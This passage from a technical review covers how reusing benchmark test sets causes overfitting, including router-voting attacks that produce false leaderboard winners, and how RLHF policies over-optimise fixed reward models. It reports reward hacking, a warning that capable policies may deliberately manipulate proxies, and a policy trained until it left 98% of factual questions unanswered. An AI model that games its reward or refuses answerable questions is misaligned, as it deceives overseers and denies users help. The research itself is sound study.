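The obvious alternative is a new test set in every round. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, give its price. To keep all $T$ rounds within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, one needs

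$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled cases in total, which is $T$ times the number for a list fixed in advance. In the running example, 1,000 rounds with 10,000 cases each come to 10 million labels. At the looser tolerance of 5 points, the total is 2.1 million. That is a lot of labelling, yet it is only a thirtieth of what the theorem for Thresholdout asks for at the same tolerance. The theorem pays off only for much longer runs. At a million questions it needs about 110 million cases, against 3.5 billion for fresh sets.

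Hubis and colleagues built ease.ml/meter, a system that hides the test set from developers and shows them one of five levels of overfitting instead of a number. They report that it can work with a tenth of the labels that fresh test sets would require.

### What happened to heavily used benchmarks

Most people who run benchmarks use neither noise nor a Ladder, and publish exact scores on the same test set for years. ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, has 50,000 test images. Researchers have published hundreds of results on them and, Feldman and colleagues estimate, probably made thousands more comparisons that they didn't publish. If the worst case were typical, most of the reported progress on ImageNet would come from overfitting to those images.

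Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2018 and 2019 by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, and new accuracy was close to a linear function of old accuracy.

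The drop counts against the level claim, since the old scores overstated how well the models would do on newly collected images. The preserved ranking supports the next-gain claim and helps explain the drop. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if adaptation had caused the losses, recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. They didn't, and Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a distribution shift between the two sets. They tried to reproduce the original distribution and had the original instructions, but their new set was still somewhat harder.

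Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also found little sign of severe overfitting from ordinary use of leaderboards in a 2019 meta-analysis of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou released a new test set for MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, and found no sign of severe overfitting there.

### Why ordinary reuse does less damage

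Mania and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that the models are very similar. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models of the same accuracy would agree in this way on 62% of the images if they made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

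Similar models tend to get the same images right and wrong, so an unusually easy test set raises both scores and leaves the difference between them nearly unchanged. If two models differ on 15% of 50,000 images, sampling noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.28 if they differ on 38%. This is one reason to trust a ranking on a shared test set more than the scores themselves.

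A test set can also be reused on more models when the models are similar. For models with average accuracy on ImageNet, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 before the risk that some score is off by a full percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models quadruples that number. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to 100 million.

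These figures are for lists fixed in advance, and they can quickly stop applying when a developer reacts to exact scores. With 50,001 possible scores per round, the tree of possible candidates has over two billion branches by the third submission. Mania and colleagues proved a theorem for the adaptive case, but its benefit depends on how similar all the models in that tree are, including those nobody built. They also measured similarity during an automated search over network designs, where earlier results guide later choices. The 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images, which is still more than chance would produce at that accuracy.

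Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. With two classes, the voting attack can use a rule that scores below 50% by reversing its answers, but with 1,000 classes, ruling out one answer leaves 999 others. The team's best practical attack on ImageNet started from a model with about 75% accuracy and voted only between that model's top two answers for each image. After 5,000 submissions it had overfitted by about 3 points, compared with the 32 points given by $\sqrt{k/n}$.

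A third reason may be that researchers take notice only of convincing improvements on the previous best score. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who do this behave as if a Ladder were in place, even though they can see every score.

### Tuning on the test set

The new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets show the combined result of many groups' work over years. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) isolated one well-known mistake, tuning hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training and are supposed to tune on separate validation data. They trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, trained a model with each, and compared the model that did best on the validation set with the one that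 did best on the test set.

Choosing configurations on the test set inflated accuracy slightly on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the architecture, or about half of the variation between runs. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the gain was between 1.0 and 1.6 points, roughly equal to the variation between runs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same configuration, so there was no gain. When configurations were chosen on the test set for every architecture, the rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one adjacent pair of architectures with nearly equal scores swapped places.

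That result holds only if all models are treated equally. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when the researchers tuned both on validation data, but RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set. If one team tunes on the test set and a rival does not, the ranking of the top models can change.

Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation "adaptive overfitting", but their procedure is hardly adaptive. Random search draws all 30 configurations without looking at any score, which amounts to fixing a short list in advance, and theory already predicts a small error in that case. They acknowledge this limitation and note that a search which learns from earlier trials could overfit more. One of their checks used 100 configurations and larger splits, and the results were much the same. The study is good evidence that picking the best of a few dozen settings on the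 test set rarely changes which architecture ranks first, but it has little bearing on cases where a developer has studied the same scores for a year.

### Several scores instead of one

ImageNet has a single headline accuracy, but language model benchmarks often report results on many tasks, and different users care about different tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked how this affects the Ladder's protection.

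They model a benchmark with $d$ criteria. In each round a developer submits a system and a user picks weights for the criteria, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score among all systems so far. For a fixed, sufficiently small error, they derived how large the test set must be to keep every report accurate over $k$ rounds:

- If $d$ is fixed, the size grows as $\log k$, as it does for a list fixed in advance.
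- If $d$ is at least some constant times $\log k$, the size grows as $\sqrt{k}$.

The second rate, $\sqrt{k}$, is the best any method can guarantee when it has to answer every adaptive question, and it already relies on adding noise to the scores. With exact scores, the test set must grow in proportion to $k$. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32. In between, the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

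The reason is that more submissions can be the best at something. Suppose three systems arrive with these error rates on two tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

If the weights are fixed and equal, the third system sets no record and the leaderboard reveals nothing about it. For a user who cares only about task 2, it leads by 30 points and its score appears. Allouah and Duchi define "frontier capacity" as the length of the longest sequence of systems in which each new one becomes the best, by a set margin, under some permitted weighting. With one score and a margin of 10 points, there can be at most ten improvements. If users may pick any single criterion, the limit grows in proportion to $d$. If they may mix the criteria freely, it grows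 exponentially, and an attacker can make nearly every submission set a record and reveal its score. Publishing only the winner's name does not remove the $\sqrt{k}$ penalty.

This is a worst-case result with unspecified constants, so we can't use it to determine whether a benchmark with ten tasks is vulnerable. Allouah and Duchi therefore attacked saved results from four real benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. The attacker picks two language models that tend to fail on different prompts and submits thousands of random routers, which send each prompt to one model or the other. Scoring a router required no new computation because the benchmarks had already published both models' results on every item. The attacker then keeps the routers that scored well and has them vote on which model should answer each prompt. With only two models to choose from, each prompt becomes a yes-or-no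 question, much like in the coin-flip test.

One version of the leaderboard revealed an overall score only when it set a record. The other revealed a router's results on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and Allouah and Duchi repeated the attack 250 times. They compared scores on the reused data with scores on held-out data from the same benchmark. A false winner is a final router that beats every genuine model on the reused data but not on the held-out data.

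| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records | Score gap, task results | False winners, overall records | False winners, task results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score during an attack. The table gives the value that one attack in ten exceeded. The final router never ranked first on held-out data, so every first place on the reused data was false. The contrast was sharpest on HELM Lite, where an attack that nearly always failed with overall scores nearly always succeeded with task results.

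Publishing only record scores was clearly not enough on the other three benchmarks, but that version lacked the minimum margin of improvement that the Ladder requires. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56% to 8% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task results. Larger margins suppress more false winners but also hide some real improvements.

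### How far the attacks apply to ordinary development

These results show that ImageNet's longevity doesn't guarantee that every public leaderboard is safe. They don't show that developers have overfitted any of the four benchmarks. None of the routers was an attempt to build a better system. A developer trying to improve a model would make far fewer submissions, and there would be some reason for the changes to work on new prompts too. Successive models would also resemble each other, which limits how many different records they can set. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. They say that finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh samples.

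Ordinary practice can, however, resemble the attack. Mania and colleagues note that the voting strategy is similar to selective ensembling, in which developers combine the models that scored best. The analyst in Dwork and colleagues' experiment was only selecting variables, which is also ordinary practice. An automated search that tries thousands of variants on one test set and merges the winners would be closer to the attack than anything in the history of ImageNet, and the reassuring evidence comes mostly from people working at human speed. Some practices, such as training on data that resembles the test, can also inflate a score without any feedback from the test set.

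A developer can check a single project without a general theory by setting aside fresh test cases at the start and using them only once, to score the first and last versions. By the formula for a list of systems fixed in advance, about 5,500 cases are enough to measure both versions to within 2 points each with 95% confidence. This will show whether a large gain on the reused test was real.

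## How far can a fixed reward model be optimised before the target stops rising?

A reward model scores answers that the policy itself writes, so those answers change as the policy trains. If developers fit the reward model once, to the starting policy's answers, and then hold it fixed, the answers it scores are in-distribution at the first step and a little less so at every step after that. This differs from an overused test set, which developers can replace with fresh cases because the cases don't depend on the system under test.

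*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score on the reward model rose during training while its real game score collapsed.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the true quality of an answer of length $x$, in hundreds of words, is $4x - x^2$, which peaks at $x=2$. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent straight lines, and that the starting policy's answers have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best least-squares line over that range is $3x + \frac16$, and its error there is at most $\frac16$. The line always rises, so optimisation makes the answers longer. At $x=2$ the line gives 6.2 for a true quality of 4, and at $x=4$ it gives 12.2 for a true quality of 0.

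Any number of extra answers with lengths below 1 would produce the same line. Answers with lengths between 2 and 3 would produce a line with slope −1, which would send the policy back towards shorter answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the argument in general form. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, training finds the reward model with the lowest expected loss on those answers. Once the policy changes, a different reward model usually has a lower expected loss on the new answers. The argument assumes that no reward model in the available family matches human preferences exactly; if quality were a straight line in $x$, a line fitted over any range would be right everywhere.

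In one illustration, the reward model is a tiny neural network and the policy picks points on a surface with many peaks and valleys. As the policy changed, the network ranked fewer pairs of the policy's points correctly, and the true reward first rose and then fell.

Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers would correct the fit, but would require new labels in every round. Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid this by reweighting the old comparisons. A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write both answers. On the plane, retraining with these weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter (1B) language model, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

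The language-model result supports the diagnosis less strongly than it appears to. The raw weights were too erratic to use, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $10^{20}$ into 1.05. In a separate single-seed comparison, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6% and two stages of the new method reached 68.6%. Keeping the original reward model and only measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy reached 67.5%, which is most of that gain.

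### A gold reward in place of people

Finding where the target stops rising requires measuring it at many points during optimisation, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6B reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and defined the target as that model's score, the gold reward.

They then had a policy write pairs of answers, and marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted every score so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward to have unit variance.

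Both methods gave a gold reward that rises and then falls. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data, and take different values for the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, the gold reward followed the predicted curve. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and it can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

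The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on gold.

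### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where } R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gain peaks at distance $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which a figure caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. It falls back to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence.

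Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ as an illustration. The peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and at 25 nats nothing remains of the gain.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-100 sampling already achieves 94% of the possible gain, and nobody could draw enough samples to lose all of that gain. The slope still gives an early warning, since it has halved by $d=1.25$ (about best-of-12), while the gold reward still has a long way to rise.

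For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where } R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

The exponential makes the location of this peak very sensitive to the coefficients. With $\alpha=1$, the peak is at 20 nats if $\beta=0.4$ and at 35 nats if $\beta=0.36$. An engineer who fitted a curve to the early part of a run and got $\beta$ wrong by a tenth would therefore misplace the peak badly, but would lose little of the gain because the curve is flat near the top. Stopping at 35 nats when the true peak is at 20 loses about 5% of the gain. The gain disappears entirely only at $e$ times the peak distance, or 148 nats.

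Both formulas permit only one turning point by construction, so fitting them can't reveal whether a second one exists.

### What the coefficients mean and what changes them

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If the proxy's error were independent, normal noise, the gold reward would be a constant fraction of the proxy score, giving a straight line with a lower slope and $\beta=0$. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to regressional error, and $\beta$ mainly to extremal error, the damage from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, because the experiment did not manipulate either kind of error separately.

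Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly enough with the logarithm of the parameter count that the peak gold score could be predicted for each size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, and the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

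Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If true, it would be useful because validation loss can be measured before optimisation starts.

Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy exploited the proxy about as quickly as the 1.2B one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. Two sizes are little evidence about much larger policies, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

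### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold reward still depended only on how many nats the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the runs settle at a shorter distance, where stopping an unpenalised run would have given the same gold reward. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them.

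If the proxy score is about $ad$, a penalised run maximises $ad - \lambda d^2$ and settles at $d = a/2\lambda$. For $a=1$, the divergence $d^2$ is then 25 nats with $\lambda=0.1$ and 100 nats with $\lambda=0.05$, so halving the penalty quadruples the divergence. The calculation does not involve the gold reward, so the run stops before the gold reward peaks only if $\lambda$ happens to be large enough.

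Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each step can move from a recent policy, which slows the drift from the starting policy even without an explicit penalty. Ackermann and colleagues improved results by measuring the penalty from a more recent policy, which suggests that a KL penalty can do more than stop a run early.

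More recent runs with a penalty show a plateau instead of a fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps with $\lambda=0.005$, using the average of two 8B reward models as gold. In the run they describe in most detail, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy kept rising. The share of the proxy gain with no matching gain in gold reward grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy, the average unmatched share at the end ranged from 41% to 66%.

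They attribute the plateau to the penalty. With a looser penalty of $\lambda=0.001$, the gold reward dropped by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at $\lambda=0.01$ and $0.05$. But the drops across all their runs ranged from 0 to 0.10, so the looser run doesn't stand out much. Even a plateau is a problem for anyone relying on the proxy, because in the run that peaked at step 370, the last 230 steps raised the proxy score without raising the target.

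### Algorithms without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference data without fitting a reward model first. They start from a known fact about the penalised objective, which is that for a reward $r$ its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known of these algorithms, substitutes this expression into the usual loss for reward models and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons, so the policy serves as its own implicit reward model.

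In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights each. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

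The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was loose, most 6.9B models did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data. The 1B models began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO declined the least, with little or no decline at 6.9B. Correcting for answer length, which these algorithms tend to exploit, did not remove the decline.

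The reinforcement learning law $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls, but it can't distinguish between the two laws. Neither law can be exactly true of a win rate, since both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

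In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the current policy writes, but the offline direct alignment algorithms tested here don't use those answers. Rafailov and colleagues show why this is risky with an example that has three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons. The first answer is preferred to the second in one comparison, and the second to the first in the other. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. This is true of a policy that splits its output evenly between them, but also of one that writes the third answer nearly all the time and splits the rest evenly between the first two. The third answer appears in neither comparison, so the data doesn't keep its probability low.

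Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate. This casts doubt on the idea that validation loss predicts robustness, although that idea concerned separate reward models.

### How the ceiling grows with the amount of data

The laws so far describe one reward model at a time, with coefficients that must come from measurements. A theoretical result from September 2026 links the target to two quantities that a developer knows in advance, the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL budget $K$. In a simple model of the problem, the largest achievable gain in the target is of order

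$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

In the model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reference policy is independent of these rewards. The optimised policy can depend on them only through the results of $M$ comparisons, and it can move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy.

The limit from $K$ uses a general inequality. For any function $f$, the average of $f$ under a new policy is at most $K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^f]$. Take $f$ to be $t$ times an answer's reward above $\mu$. For a normal distribution the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

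$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t>0$, and $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a bound of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

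The number of comparisons $M$ limits the expected reward because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The rewards are independent, so the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, whose expected reward remains $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of $2M$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean.

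A simple procedure achieves a gain of this order. It uses the $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which determines their complete ranking. It then draws about $e^K$ of these answers at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and selects the highest-ranked. This uses at most $K$ nats. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives the same order of growth once there are enough comparisons.

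Beyond roughly $K=\log M$, a larger KL budget is of no use, and $\log M$ grows very slowly:

| Comparisons $M$ | Usable budget, $\log M$ (nats) | Ceiling on the gain, relative to 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.29 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1.41 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 2.00 |

Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats. Doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The theory gives only the order of growth, so a developer can use the last column for ratios but can't rely on 11.5 nats as the stopping point for 100,000 comparisons.

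In the formula, the gold reward has a ceiling but never declines. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy that relies only on those comparisons then has an average gold reward equal to its average proxy score, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the target. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured came from trained reward models, which can give high scores to answers that their training data provides no evidence about.

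### Testing the square-root-logarithmic law

The researchers behind this result tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted $a + b f(M)$ to the peaks of ten reward models, for four choices of $f$. With the 0.6B proxies and noiseless labels, the share of variation explained ($R^2$) was:

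| $f(M)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it barely separates $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$. With a third of the labels flipped by added noise, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxies, at 0.954 against 0.951. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better, but the margin was small. For the 4B proxy, it scored 0.970 against 0.963 under a second optimisation method, which reweights the sampled answers by $e^{r/\lambda}$ to approximate penalised reinforcement learning.

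The two forms, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, were almost bound to give close results. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ runs from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root departs from a straight line between its endpoints by at most 4% of its total rise. The forms also remain close in extrapolation. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74% under $\log M$, a difference that hardly matters for most planning purposes.

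The match with the theory is looser than the $R^2$ values suggest. The experiments increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. The test prompts also appeared in no comparison, and the theory allows no gain on such prompts because it assumes independent rewards. The proof leaves out the ability of real reward models to generalise from one answer to another. The fits also use only the peak of each curve, so they don't test the part of the formula that involves $K$.

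### Limits of the gold reward and of KL

All these curves depend on who or what supplies the gold reward. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, compares simulated annotators with real people. When people supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgements, win rates rose with the proxy score up to a point and then fell. Simulated annotators reproduced the fall when the researchers varied the annotators and added random errors to the labels. When a single GPT-4 prompt did all the judging, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 wrongly appeared much better than reinforcement learning. This prompt agreed with the human majority more often than the varied annotators did, so high agreement with people does not guarantee that a simulated target will start falling where the human one does.

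The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels cause much of the decline by making the reward model worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and the gold reward still fell.

Wang and colleagues were more careful than most with their gold reward. Their two gold models had a correlation of 0.925, and two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs. Yet the average gold reward did not reflect some large changes in behaviour. Before optimisation, the Llama policy answered 35% of a set of plain factual questions correctly and left 21% unanswered. After training against the Llama-based proxy, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up, although the gold reward on ordinary prompts had merely stopped rising.

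KL divergence is of limited use for comparing optimisation methods. For best-of-n it is about $\log n$ nats, while in unpenalised reinforcement learning it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A peak at 6 nats for one method therefore can't be used to predict where the other will peak. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy for the same gold reward, and later reaches a higher peak.

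Even within penalised training, the KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't determine the gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression, which follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\lambda$ minus a constant. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big).$$

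The gain in the optimised reward depends on the divergence in both directions, and the usual plots show only the first.

For best-of-n, studies usually calculate the divergence on the horizontal axis with the standard formula, which gives only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with 200 possible answers in which the true divergence levels off until $n$ is large enough to find the next good answer, then climbs again. On such a task, a law fitted against the formula would put the turning point in the wrong place, even if the gold reward were perfect.

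None of these curves comes from optimising against an ensemble of reward models, which developers sometimes use to make a proxy harder to exploit.

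## Does fresh feedback in every round keep the score predictive?

When a policy drifts away from the answers its reward model learned from, the obvious remedy is to keep labelling. In each round of iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the current policy, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons and then optimise the policy against it. When optimisation begins, the reward model scores the same kind of answer it has just learned from.

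Fresh labels correct the direction of the policy's next step, but they don't limit its size. In the earlier example, an answer of $x$ hundred words has true quality $4x-x^2$, which peaks at 200 words, and the reward model can only be a straight line. If the policy's lengths are spread evenly over a range of 100 words centred on $c$ hundred words, the best-fitting line has slope $4-2c$. Each round refits the line to fresh labels and moves the centre by $s$ times the slope, which multiplies the gap between $c$ and the ideal length by $1-2s$. With $s=\frac14$, the gap halves each round, and the centre goes from 50 words to 125, 163 and 181. With $s=1$, the centre jumps from 50 words to 350, then back to 50, and keeps alternating. Each jump raises the current reward model's score by 9 points but leaves the average quality unchanged.

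Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic were early users of this procedure. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they used it to collect more comparisons between good answers, which were scarce in their original dataset. Answers from the updated models filled in the upper tail of the scores, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the static dataset. The crowdworkers' ratings also rose during training but did not match the reward model's predictions, so even with fresh data the score did not accurately forecast the gain.

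### What the single-round law implies for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning law, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, to this case. If $k$ equal rounds share the distance $d$, each contributes a gold reward of

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right),$$

and together they yield

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Iteration therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The $\alpha$ term stays the same, so new rounds do nothing about the regressional error that Gao and colleagues associate with it. For $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and a total distance of $d=5$:

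| Rounds $k$ | Distance per round | Added by iteration | Total gold reward | Highest gold reward at any distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.39 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.77 | 4.55 | 7.17 |

The last column follows from the same formula. The total gain is $k$ times the gain from one round at distance $d/k$, so the peak is $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away. This very optimistic prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, which means that each new reward model must score an improved policy as accurately as the first scored the original. It also assumes that distances add up, so that two rounds of 2.5 leave the policy at a distance of 5 from the reference policy.

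With $d$ fixed, the formula grows without limit as $k$ increases, because the single-round law has an infinite slope at zero distance. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some maximum number of rounds, but they did not run the experiment to find that number. The formula also doesn't account for the new labels each round requires. A developer who can collect $k$ sets of comparisons could instead train one reward model on all of them, which would also raise the gold reward.

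### Four rounds with a gold reward

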